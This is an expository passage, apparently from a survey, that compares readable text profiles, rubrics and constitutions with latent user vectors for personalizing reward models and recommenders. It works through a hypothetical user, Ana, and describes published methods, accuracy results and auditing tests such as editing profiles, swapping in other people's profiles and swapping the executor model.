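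The published summaries show no sign of such a code. They also helped GPT-4o, which was not involved in the training, predict people's choices, so at least some of the useful information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Vagueness seems a more realistic problem. One published summary describes a PRISM participant as leaning towards a balance between detail and brevity, and attributes a preference for clear explanations to "the assistant" instead of the user. Almost anyone could accept that description, and it is hard to say how it should change an answer. The reward model may still have learned to respond to that wording in a specific way that a reader couldn't guess.

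Sorensen and colleagues don't train the writer, so training can't reward it for developing a code. An untrained writer can still produce a vague profile.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI selects principles

In AI development, a *constitution* is a list of written principles that a model uses to judge responses. Developers usually start with the principles and use them to produce judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the judgements and look for the principles, by seeking the constitution c that maximizes

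agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes using c), with at most n principles in c

Agreement is the percentage of choices that come out the same. The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees each pair of responses with the recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar proposals.
3. The system picks one proposal at random from each group.
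4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. The principle can favour the first response, favour the second, or be irrelevant.
5. The system discards principles that don't help, or that are relevant to too few pairs (10% by default). It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

Suppose the method runs on 20 of Ana's past choices, only one of which concerned health:

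| Candidate principle | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the shorter response | 12 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Select the response without jokes | 6 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Select the more polite response | 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Select the response that gives sources for health claims | 1 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

With n set to 2, the constitution contains the principles on length and jokes. Even with n set to 4, it would exclude the principle on health sources, which is relevant to only 5% of the choices. Ana may still care about that principle most, because vote counts measure how often a principle applies, not how much is at stake when it does. An auditor with the full table could see what the method left out, so the operator should log the rejected candidates and their votes along with the final list.

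Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, identify a weakness at the start of the process. Later steps filter the proposals but never rewrite them, so the result can be no better than what the model writes after seeing a single pair. In their test runs, many proposals were too specific, including one about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Because step 3 picks a proposal at random to represent each group, one of these can end up representing a whole group. They suggest prompting for more general principles and picking the proposal closest to the centre of each group.

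Findeis and colleagues also made a personal constitution of three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from unnamed chat models. One user had supplied only 9 choices and the other 12, too few to hold any back for testing.

Several constitutions can fit the same past choices equally well, as can rotated copies of Ana's vector. But the constitutions may disagree on new choices, whereas the rotated copies always agree. If every joke-free answer Ana has chosen was also the shorter one, "select the shorter response" and "select the response without jokes" fit equally well. They conflict when she must choose between a long answer without jokes and a short one with them. An auditor can test the two principles by offering her that choice, and Ana may be able to settle the matter by reading them and saying which is hers.

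But her answer may not match her behaviour. From one general dataset, the method extracted principles favouring verbose or redundant responses. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed these principles, and stress that a principle can match a person's choices without having caused them. If Ana rejected such a principle, the vote count would still support it, and the operator would have to decide whether to follow her statement or her past choices.

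### Scoring a response against a personal rubric

Once a rubric exists, the system needs a rule for turning it into a score. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, use the share of lines that a response satisfies:

S = (1/m) Σ 1[response satisfies r_j]

Here m is the number of lines and r_j is line j. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the response satisfies the line and 0 otherwise.

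Suppose Ana asks whether an afternoon coffee will keep her awake. Response A answers in two sentences and cites a sleep study. Response B is also two sentences long, but cites nothing and ends with a pun.

| Ana's rubric | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers short | 1 | 1 |
| Give sources for health claims | 1 | 0 |
| No jokes | 1 | 0 |
| S | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Ana's vector also gave each of two responses a score, but here she can see which lines B lost points on. She can also see that the formula counts every line equally. Without the pun, B would score 0.67, the same as a long answer with a source and no joke. If sources matter more to her, the rubric needs weights. Counting the source line twice would give the unsourced answer 2/4 and the long one 3/4.

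The formula also has no category for irrelevant lines. If Ana asks for a synonym, the executor must still mark the line about health sources as satisfied or not. Marking it as satisfied gives every answer the same extra point, which inflates all the scores without changing the ranking. Inverse Constitutional AI avoids this by allowing "irrelevant" as a vote.

Qiu and colleagues derive the rubric from texts the person wrote, such as product reviews. A language model reads some of them and proposes criteria that each cover a single feature. The system keeps a criterion only if a set share of those texts satisfies it, or all of them at the strictest setting. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for rubrics that score the person's own writing above imitations by other personalized systems. Without this comparison, training produced rubrics so permissive that the imitations usually passed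 too.

Such a rubric would describe how Ana writes, which may differ from what she wants to read. People who write long reviews may want short answers. The training also favours whatever distinguishes her writing from an imitator's, possibly a punctuation habit she has never noticed and doesn't care about. As with PLUS, the reward doesn't depend on whether she would recognize herself in the text.

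### Summaries in place of a recommender's user vector

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, propose the same idea for recommender systems. One component turns a history of ratings or clicks into a short summary, and another ranks items using only that summary. Their definition limits the summary's length. A longer summary could hold more about a person's tastes but would take that person more effort to check.

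They illustrate this with an invented film viewer who liked *The Shawshank Redemption*. The system's first summary includes an interest in films about prison, and its recommendations include *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. The viewer then rewrites the summary, leaving out prison films and adding that they like Pixar films but have seen them all. The new recommendations drop both prison films and include *The Iron Giant*, an animated film from another studio. The example shows how the system should behave and is not a test result. It also shows that viewers can use free text to say what they would like to watch in future, even if nothing in their history suggests it.

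Ranking from the summary alone is a strict requirement that a readable system can easily fail to meet. Radlinski and colleagues note that a 2019 system generated sentences about a user's likes and dislikes from weighted tags. The recommender still used the weights, which the sentences didn't show. A user could have approved every sentence without knowing how much weight the recommender gave each preference.

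The proposal to rank films using a short summary might need an exception, because the summary can't list every film someone has watched and a recommender that avoids repeats has to consult the viewing history. The summary would still determine the ranking if the system used the history only to remove films already seen. Using the history to rank films would bring back the hidden profile, and an auditor would have to check the code to tell how the history was being used.

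### What reaches the model beside the text

The methods also differ in how much personal data the executor receives besides the readable text. The table describes the methods as their designers tested or proposed them, and a commercial version could add other inputs.

| Method | What an operator can log | What the person could edit | Personal history that the executor also reads |
|---|---|---|---|
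| Reflective verbal reward design | The full conversation, including the system's suggestions | No separate summary, but the person can add comments | The examples the person explained |
| Value profiles | The ratings and the profile | The profile | None, though one variant adds demographic details |
| SynthesizeMe | The surviving explanations, the persona and the selected choices | The persona | The selected past choices |
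| PLUS | The past conversations, the instruction and the summary | The summary | None |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Every candidate principle and its votes | The principles | None |
| Personal rubrics | The criteria and how many past texts satisfied each one | The criteria | None |
| Recommender summaries | The history and the summary | The summary, in free text | None for ranking, but possibly a list of items already seen |

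Editing the text may not be enough if the executor also receives the user's past choices. Suppose Ana deletes a fondness for jokes from her SynthesizeMe persona. If she picked the funnier answer in one of the selected examples, the prompt still contains evidence for the preference she removed. She would need to see and remove that example as well.

Even where the executor reads only the text, a later update can undo an edit. To update a profile, the operator runs the writer again, and if the history hasn't changed, the new profile may restore the line Ana deleted. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but did not test this. Radlinski and colleagues propose separating statements the person has made or confirmed from those the system has only inferred. An update could then rewrite the inferred statements and leave Ana's own unchanged.

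## Does readability cost accuracy, and for which users?

In most published comparisons, readable text predicts people's preferences about as well as a vector, and sometimes better, so these results give operators little accuracy reason to keep the vector. But on real people's choices, neither form has improved much on a model that has no information about the individual.

### Summaries against vectors in chat

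The most direct comparison comes from PLUS, which trains a summarizer and a reward model together. Nam and colleagues tested PLUS against three alternatives: variational preference learning, which stored each person as 512 numbers; a reward model that read the person's past examples in full; and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which each model scored the chosen response higher, so guessing would get about 50%.

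| Test data | No personalization | Vector | Raw past examples | PLUS summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users who like cats or dogs | 44.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| The same models, tested on fans of rabbits or birds | 49.5 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 93.7 |
| Simulated users who value helpfulness or honesty | 58.1 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 69.4 |
| Simulated users who value some of four qualities | 53.5 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
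| Real people (PRISM), new conversations | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Real people (PRISM) absent from training | 62.9 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 59.7 |

Nam and colleagues report a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalized method on new users and topics, but none of their comparisons gives exactly that figure. The test that best fits that description uses rabbits and birds. In it, PLUS beat the raw examples by 21 points, or 29%, and the vector by 49 points. This is a toy problem with 200 test items, and the model only has to learn which animal someone likes. A summary can name an animal that wasn't in the training data, whereas the vector was trained only to separate cat lovers from dog lovers.

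On real people, the lead over the vector shrank to 2.5 points. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each accuracy is uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. For people who weren't in the training data, all three personalized methods did worse than the unpersonalized model. Nam and colleagues think the unpersonalized model succeeded by predicting the majority's choice, and that PRISM is too small for the variety of tastes it contains.

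GPT-4o's accuracy on new PRISM users rose from 65.9% to 72.1% when it could read the summaries, while the stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without them. Nam and colleagues also report that personalized GPT-4o responses beat the default ones 72% of the time, but the judge was a reward model that relied on each user's survey answers. A reward model of that kind predicted new users' choices only 62.3% of the time, so the win rate is weak evidence that people would prefer the personalized responses.

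### How much of a person's ratings a profile keeps

Sorensen and colleagues asked how much is lost when a language model condenses someone's ratings into a value profile. They trained one model to predict ratings with no information about the rater, another with the rater's past ratings, and a third with the profile written from those ratings. They then measured each model's loss on new raters, which is the average of −log(probability given to the actual answer). The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers this loss:

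share kept = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with ratings)

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with past ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the predictive information on each of the four larger datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgements. In the moral judgements dataset, each "rater" is a value or a right instead of a person. The percentage doesn't show how predictable the raters were, since a profile could keep 70% of the information even if there was very little to begin with. Sorensen and colleagues also didn't test a user vector, so the result measures what is lost by summarizing, not what is lost by using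 words instead of numbers.

The profiles held more usable information than demographic details on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was the political survey, where party leanings predicted answers well. Profiles and demographics together generally did best, which gives an operator a reason to give the model personal details that the profile doesn't show.

### Text profiles in recommender systems

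Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, replaced the user vector with a profile of at most 200 tokens (word fragments) that a language model wrote from the user's reviews. On Amazon film reviews, their better version had a typical error of 0.941 stars, compared with 0.925 for matrix factorization. On a ranking measure that equals 1 when each user's favourites come first, it scored 0.940, compared with 0.941. It was slightly further behind on hotel reviews.

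The ranking test was easy because the systems only had to reorder items that the user had already chosen and rated. Ranking items by their number of ratings, with no personalization, scored 0.896.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, September 2026) largely reproduced these figures and added a comparison with raw reviews. The original study's published comparison was with matrix factorization and other recommenders, although it is sometimes credited with showing that profiles match raw review histories. In the reproduction, profiles had an average error of 0.784 stars and a ranking score of 0.929, compared with 0.763 and 0.926 for raw reviews. The raw input held at most five recent reviews, while the average user had written about 60, so the profiles performed about as well as a small sample of the history, not all of it.

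Mamie and van den Bergh then replaced the user's information with other people's reviews of the film. The ranking score rose to 0.934, the highest of the three, so a system can evidently do well on this test without personalizing.

They therefore tried a harder test. For each of 200 users, they hid one film the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed, and recorded how high each system ranked it. A score of 1 means the system ranked the film first, and 0.5 is the average score for random ranking.

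| System | What training rewarded | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | Ranking | 0.806 |
| Most popular films | None | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorization | Predicting ratings | 0.547 |
| Text profile and film title | Predicting ratings | 0.542 |
| Text profile, title and description | Predicting ratings | 0.510 |

The text profile did badly, but so did the user vector trained on the same task. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute both results to the task. Every training example is a film that the person chose to watch, so the training data contain no mismatches between person and film. The model can predict ratings fairly well by learning how generously each person rates and how good each film is. When Mamie and van den Bergh changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, predicted ratings rose by similar amounts for romance, action and crime films,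 and the rankings barely changed. Ramos and colleagues had found that adding a preference brought more matching items into the top ten, so the evidence on editing these profiles conflicts.

Training the text for ranking gives much better results. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a language model for writing profiles that helped a recommender find the person's next item in the whole catalogue. On books, this method scored 0.274 on a ranking measure, against 0.259 for the best of five latent recommenders. On films, it scored 0.049, against 0.056 for the best latent recommender. Most of the latent systems couldn't use the item descriptions that the text system used, so the lead on books may come from that extra information.

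Gao and colleagues also measured how much summarizing reduced accuracy. On films, a version that read the descriptions of the person's four past films directly, without a profile, scored 0.054. This closed most of the gap between the text profile and the best latent system, which suggests that summarizing caused much of the shortfall. Halving the profile's limit from 512 tokens to 256 lowered the score by only 2%, but a limit of 64 tokens lowered it by 35%. A profile that takes a few seconds to check may therefore be noticeably less accurate than one that fills a page.

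### How well reward models capture individuals at all

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different person and paired with a rubric of what that person wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid satisfying it. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher.

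The best score on any of the three topic areas was 75.94%, also from Gemini 3 Flash. Neither it nor the other 16 general models in the main test received any information about the person, so the score measures how often a generic judgement agrees with a personal one. Ma and colleagues point out that many personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice. The two responses also differed in other ways. Human raters rated the rubric-avoiding responses lower for general helpfulness, by 0.67 points out of 5 in one area. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked the right response up to 65% of the time.

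Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the person's actual rubric. A high score was likely, since the same model had written the responses to fit or avoid that rubric. Still, the gap suggests that inferring what someone wants is harder for models than applying a written list of their preferences. General reward models became less accurate when given the person's raw question history. Having a separate model first turn the history into a rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often produced a net gain. These results give Ana a reason to write the rubric herself.

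Ma and colleagues also compared SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona, with two latent methods, variational preference learning and PAL. Which method did best depended on the size of the underlying Llama model. With the larger model, variational preference learning averaged 66.6% accuracy across the three areas and SynthesizeMe averaged 59.9%. With the smaller model, SynthesizeMe averaged 67.1% and variational preference learning 56.3%. PAL came last of the three both times. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model without the persona beat all three with the smaller model, at 70.4%.

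This comparison provides little evidence about text and vectors in general. The benchmark has one question per person, so the latent methods couldn't infer tastes from several past choices as they normally would. The adapted SynthesizeMe also converted its persona into a vector before scoring, which removed much of the difference between the two forms.

### Preferences people show but cannot state

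Ana may consistently choose answers with a certain rhythm without being able to describe it. Her past choices reflect this preference, but a summary of them may leave it out. Sorensen and colleagues expect their profiles to work less well for people whose values are hard to express in ordinary language, and they tested only English profiles. Some of the information their profiles lost may be hard to put into words, but the model that wrote them may also have left out preferences it could have described.

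In the film test by Gao and colleagues, doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens closed only about a fifth of the gap between the profile and the full descriptions.

Ana can't find this omission by reading her profile, because she couldn't have stated the preference either. An auditor with her rating history could find it by predicting her later choices twice, once from the profile and once from the raw ratings. If the ratings predict them much better, the profile is missing something. A vector may capture the preference. The auditor would then see accurate predictions but still not know what Ana likes.

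### Dislikes that reviews leave out

People mostly review things they expected to enjoy. The average rating in both datasets used by Ramos and colleagues was 4 out of 5, and they found that the vast majority of profiles contained only likes. Their method of choosing what to include makes this worse. It ranks each topic by

|average rating| × share of reviews about the topic × statistical strength

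with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and statistical strength capped at 2. Suppose Ana has written 60 reviews. Twenty are about action films, with an average of +0.5, and two are about horror films, with an average of −0.8. If both topics reach the cap, action scores 0.5 × 20/60 × 2 = 0.33 and horror scores 0.8 × 2/60 × 2 = 0.05. Ana's dislike is stronger than her liking, but it has little chance of making the top five topics because she avoids horror films.

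This gap is easy to see in text profiles. An auditor can count how many mention a dislike, and Ana can notice that hers doesn't mention horror. Adding her dislike of horror may not be enough, since Ramos and colleagues warn that the recommender was trained on few negative statements and responds poorly to them. Counting negative numbers in a file of vectors wouldn't reveal the gap, because the sign of a learned feature is arbitrary. The auditor would have to test the system on films that people dislike, and would need to ask people which those are because the logs contain few of them.

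### Tastes that change quickly

In *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to decide what to keep in its written memory of each user. During training, they judged these decisions using a shared rubric for all users and an additional rubric that adapted the standard to each user. The additional rubrics raised overall accuracy on one test from 70.3% to 76.8%, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points for users whose preferences changed often and who used the assistant a lot.

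Han and colleagues suggest that these users' preferences changed before the system could gather reliable evidence about them. The finding is tentative because it comes from 20 simulated users split into four groups. The study also compares personal rubrics with a shared one, so it doesn't show whether text or vectors handle changing preferences better.

An auditor could not find the cause by reading a rubric, because the finished product doesn't contain one. Training absorbed the rubrics' effect into weights that all users share. The assistant's memory is still plain text, so a user could spot an outdated entry, and an auditor could too if the entries were dated. A vector has no dated entries, but an auditor who has the person's choices and the shared features can fit a second vector to recent choices only and check whether it predicts the next ones better than the original does. With either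 form, the problem wouldn't show in overall accuracy, so the auditor needs separate results for users whose tastes change quickly.

### People unlike the training population

Kang requires that the training users' weights cover the relevant directions. Whether they do depends on the matrix G, the average of λλᵀ over all users, where λ is a user's list of weights. If the learned features for some response have error g, the training data can reveal that error only to the extent that gᵀGg is above zero.

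Suppose two training users have weights (1, 0) and (2, 0). Then gᵀGg = 2.5 × g₁², where g₁ is the error in the first feature. The error in the second feature doesn't appear in this expression, so it could be any size without affecting how well the model fits these users. Kang's theorems cover a fixed set of users, but the same arithmetic shows the risk to a newcomer. If the second feature is off by 1 for some response, both training users' rewards are still correct, but Ana's is off by 1.5 because her weight on that feature is −1.5. Asking Ana more questions would refine her weights but wouldn't correct the feature.

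Text profiles also depend on the training population, because the model that reads them learned from particular people. On PRISM users absent from training, personalizing with either PLUS summaries or vectors was less accurate than using the unpersonalized model. Errors are easier to locate with text, though, because Ana can check each line of her profile, which she can't do with a vector. If she confirms every line and the predictions are still wrong, either the executor is misreading the profile or the profile leaves something out.

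With the full file of user weights, however, an auditor can look for directions in which the training users' weights are all close to zero, a check that has no equivalent for text. Rotating or stretching the vectors can't supply a direction that is missing altogether, so the result doesn't depend on which of the equivalent files the operator stored. The check can't reveal a preference that none of the features represents. To find one, the auditor needs choices from people who were left out of the training data, and separate accuracy figures for them.

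## Does the readable text decide what the system does?

Ana's assistant might give her long answers even though her rubric asks for short ones. The executor may be applying "short" differently than she intended, which is a failure of faithfulness, or something outside the rubric may be lengthening the answers, which is a failure of completeness. An auditor can't tell which has happened by rereading the rubric and has to experiment on the system.

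### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. They studied the kind of constitutions that Inverse Constitutional AI extracts from past choices, and divided the process into three roles. The *discoverer* model proposes the principles. The *annotator* applies each principle to a pair of responses and records a vote of A, B, or "not applicable". The *executor* makes the final choice.

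Usually, a language model reads the whole constitution and picks a response. It has to work out which principles matter and what to do when they conflict, and nobody can see how it does so. A formula can make the choice by a visible rule instead. A *majority vote* picks the response that more principles favor. A *priority vote* follows whichever applicable principle has the best record on past choices.

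Suppose Ana's rubric now has five lines, and she asks whether magnesium helps with sleep. Response A is two sentences long, with no jokes or sources. Response B is three paragraphs long, opens with a pun and cites a clinical trial.

| Principle | How often it matched her past choices | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers short | 62% | A |
| No jokes | 60% | A |
| Give sources for health claims | 70% | B |
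| Use metric units | 75% | Not applicable |
| Don't give away the endings of films | 66% | Not applicable |

A majority vote picks A by two to one. A priority vote picks B, because the line about sources has the best record of the three that apply. Another reasonable rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the principle's accuracy. The votes for A then total about 0.90 and the vote for B counts for 0.85, so A wins narrowly. If the line about sources had been right 72% of the time, its vote would count for 0.94 and B would win.

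Someone who had only the five lines could not tell which answer Ana would get. The outcome also depends on the annotator, because a model that didn't classify the pun as a joke would mark that line as not applicable, leaving one vote for each response. The version of majority vote that Clifford and colleagues used breaks such ties in favour of response A.

### How much the executor matters

To measure this, Clifford and colleagues used three collections of human choices: PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. They ran the process on each collection with six language models, making 18 combinations. Each constitution had 30 principles. Each executor then predicted choices that had not been used to build the constitutions. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations, in percent. "Refined" principles come from an improved discovery method.

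| Executor | Agreement with the language model, original principles | Agreement, refined principles | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | – | – | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 71.0 | 75.2 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many small decision trees combined | 72.8 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Single decision tree | 67.3 | 74.8 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

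Given the same 30 principles, the language model and the majority vote chose differently about 27% of the time. Two coin flips would differ 50% of the time, so the text influences the choice, but a lot still depends on how it is applied.

One reason is that most principles rarely apply. With DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the average principle applied to only 7% of comparisons, so about two of the 30 applied to a typical pair. Where none applies, a majority vote falls back on its tie rule, while a language model can still choose an answer based on its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues think this explains why the language model was more accurate with the original principles. If so, some of that accuracy came from the model's preferences, and the constitution explains less of it.

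The refined method tests each proposed principle on a small sample, discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and has a model rewrite the borderline ones. Many of the resulting principles include exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the prompt asks for brevity. Agreement rose between every pair of executors. The language model's accuracy barely changed, but the majority vote became almost as accurate. An operator with well-written principles could therefore replace the language model with the majority vote, which anyone can recompute, and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy, which is within the margin of error.

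The choice of open rule still matters. A decision tree small enough to read will tend to apply a few principles in order and ignore the combined weight of the rest, though some auditors might prefer a tree because they can follow it like a flowchart. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over d principles, when d is odd and every principle applies. For 29 principles that is 16,384. A priority vote needs only 2d + 1, or 59, even when some principles don't apply.

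Constitutions with similar accuracy can contain different principles. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of choices. The DeepSeek list included showing understanding of the user's concern and focusing on relationships, while the GPT-4o mini list included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice on cash flow.

These constitutions all summarize many people's choices, so the percentages may not apply to one person's rubric. Ana's three lines also leave open whether brevity or sources should take priority.

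### Whether models read a principle the same way

Clifford and colleagues also had all six models annotate using the same principles. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time for original principles and 73.0% for refined ones. When a single model repeated the task, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

Most of the disagreement between models therefore also appears when the same model is rerun with nothing changed. Different models disagreed on about 28% of votes, and repeated runs of one model disagreed on about 20%, which leaves roughly 8 percentage points for differences in how models read the text. Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as repeated runs of one model, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 nano agreed on 65.4%. Replacing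 one capable model with another may change the meaning of a principle very little, but moving to a small, cheap model could change it a lot.

### Wording that leaves less to the executor

Other evidence suggests that text can determine nearly everything a system does if it contains precise questions and specifies how to combine the answers. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade security reports on invented computer networks. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. Each rubric was a list of yes/no questions, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

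The pass rate depended much more on the questions than on the grader. The three graders passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports when they used six questions per network written by a researcher. When they used twelve questions written by a model, they passed between 0% and 4.2%, mostly because those questions required content that was not part of the task, such as recommended fixes.

The rule for combining answers also mattered. For another set of model-written questions, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the questions unchanged. The graders diverged only when the scale was vague. When asked to score reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities, with only a 5 counting as a pass, they passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of correct reports.

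These graders came from one company, and it is easier to settle whether a report mentions an open storage folder than whether an answer is polite. The result still suggests how to write a rubric that an auditor can test. The question "Does the answer contain a joke?", with an instruction to reject any answer that does, leaves the executor less to interpret than "prefer a serious tone".

An auditor who can run the system can check whether the readable text determines the system's behavior by editing the text, swapping in someone else's, changing the executor, or removing every other input.

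### Edit the text and predict the change

The auditor changes one line of the text, writes down what should happen, and compares the results before and after the change. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on film recommenders that read a written profile. It added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of one of 94 topics (19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as a dog dying). Each topic was tested with ten users, for a total of 940 tests in each direction.

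In each test the system ranked 100 films, 50 with the topic and 50 without. The score was the share of the 2,500 possible pairings in which the film with the topic ranked higher, so a random order scores 0.5 on average.

| Edit and system | Average change in score | Change in pairings out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| "More", language model ranks the films | +0.048 | 119 more |
| "Less", language model ranks the films | −0.027 | 67 fewer |
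| "More", films ranked by text similarity | +0.064 | 159 more |
| "Less", films ranked by text similarity | +0.047 | 118 more |

The language model moved 89 of the 94 topics in the right direction when asked for more and 76 when asked for less, but the changes were small and a single user might not notice them. The text-similarity system converts the profile and each film's description into vectors and ranks films by how close they are. It failed completely when asked for less, because a sentence such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" brings the profile closer to mystery films, so a user who asked to avoid a topic would see more of it.

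Results also varied by topic. Requests for fewer films of a genre lowered the score by 0.065 on average, but those about content warnings lowered it by only 0.017. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies changed it by 0.001, or about three pairings. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues added a note to each film's description saying whether the topic applied. The average drop for content warnings then grew tenfold, to 0.172. Evidently, the model could follow the instruction but had lacked information about which films it covered. These figures exclude 53 warnings that the model often misinterpreted or refused to write about.

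An auditor who checks only whether a profile affects the ratings could pass a system even if the profile has little effect on its rankings. When Mamie and van den Bergh edited profiles from romance to crime, the rankings barely changed. They also measured why predicted ratings differed across 25 profiles and 24 films. When the system could read film descriptions, the profile accounted for 48.5% of the variation, but most of that influence raised or lowered all of a person's ratings together. Only 16.1% of the variation came from the match between a particular profile and a particular film, and this fell to 4.1% without the descriptions.

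The researchers then changed the model's internal activations, shifting them from romance towards crime. A simple classifier's estimate, based on those activations, of the probability that the user liked crime rose from 6% to 100%, partly because of how the researchers had built the test. But the average predicted rating for crime films fell only from 3.999 to 3.984. Evidence that a model represents a preference therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

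The auditor should also try edits that should not change the system's output. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score responses using a rubric in which the highest number meant "excellent". The researchers then reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent", and converted the new scores back to the old scale. A model that followed the words would have given the same scores after conversion.

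They also ran the original rubric twice, because models don't always repeat their own scores. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the rubric was unchanged and 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a drop of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%, a drop of about 4 points. Without the repeat run, the two models would have looked about equally reliable. Across seven models and five datasets, the drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. Any edit test needs this kind of repeat run, or the auditor may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the text.

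### Swap in another person's text

If Ana's assistant works as well for her with a stranger's profile as with her own, her profile isn't what personalizes it. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six tasks, including predicting the star rating a person gave with a review and writing headlines in a journalist's style. Each profile was a selection of text records of what the person had done before, rather than a written summary.

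They measured output quality on an index where the person's own profile scores 100. They also measured how much a profile raised the correct answer's average log-probability per token, compared with no profile.

| Profile the model received | Quality | Gain over no profile |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Similar records from other people | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| Random records from other people | 98.5 | 0.012 |
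| Someone else's entire profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

A gain of 0.041 means that each token became about 4% more likely. Nearly 60% of that gain remained when similar records from other people were used instead, so the benefit came largely from something other than personal information. Past records also serve as worked examples, and a model may write a better headline after seeing a few headlines by anyone. Comparing Ana's profile with no profile would count this general help as an effect of her personal details.

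The choice of stranger affects the result. Someone else's entire profile kept only about an eighth of the gain, but it also differed in subject matter. The similar records are a fairer comparison because Liu, Qiu and colleagues matched them on task, subject, length and relevance to the request. They found suitable matches for 87.5% of records, so the result doesn't cover the most unusual ones.

The quality index changed by only two points even when the whole profile was wrong. In a separate test on a similar index, the model scored about 96 with no profile. Since personalization added little to these tasks, an auditor looking only at overall quality could easily miss that a system had mixed up its users' profiles.

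### Swap the executor

In this test, the auditor gives the same text and requests to different models, or to a model and an open rule such as a majority vote, and lists the cases where the results differ. Operators also switch models under the same text whenever they upgrade the model behind an assistant. Ana's rubric would stay the same, but the new model might apply it differently, so a result from before the upgrade is weak evidence about the system after it.

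Clifford and colleagues suggest using these differences to find principles that are too vague or that conflict without a stated priority, and having people revise them. Ana's list might include every health question that has both a good short answer and a good sourced one. She could settle them all by adding one line saying that sources matter more than brevity.

Agreement between executors is weaker evidence, because they can share a misreading. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models from three companies apply the same rubrics, then had one of the models rewrite the clauses they disagreed on most, without seeing any human ratings. On news summaries, agreement among the five rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from no change. On two other datasets, neither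 kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. An auditor therefore needs Ana's own judgement on some cases, including some where all the executors agree.

### Remove every other input

Editing and swapping can show that the text has an effect, but they can't show that nothing else does. To test for other influences, the auditor keeps the text fixed and removes or changes everything else. The auditor can do this without access to the code by setting up two accounts with different histories, giving them the same profile, and making the same request from both. If the results differ by more than repeated requests from one account do, something besides the profile is influencing them.

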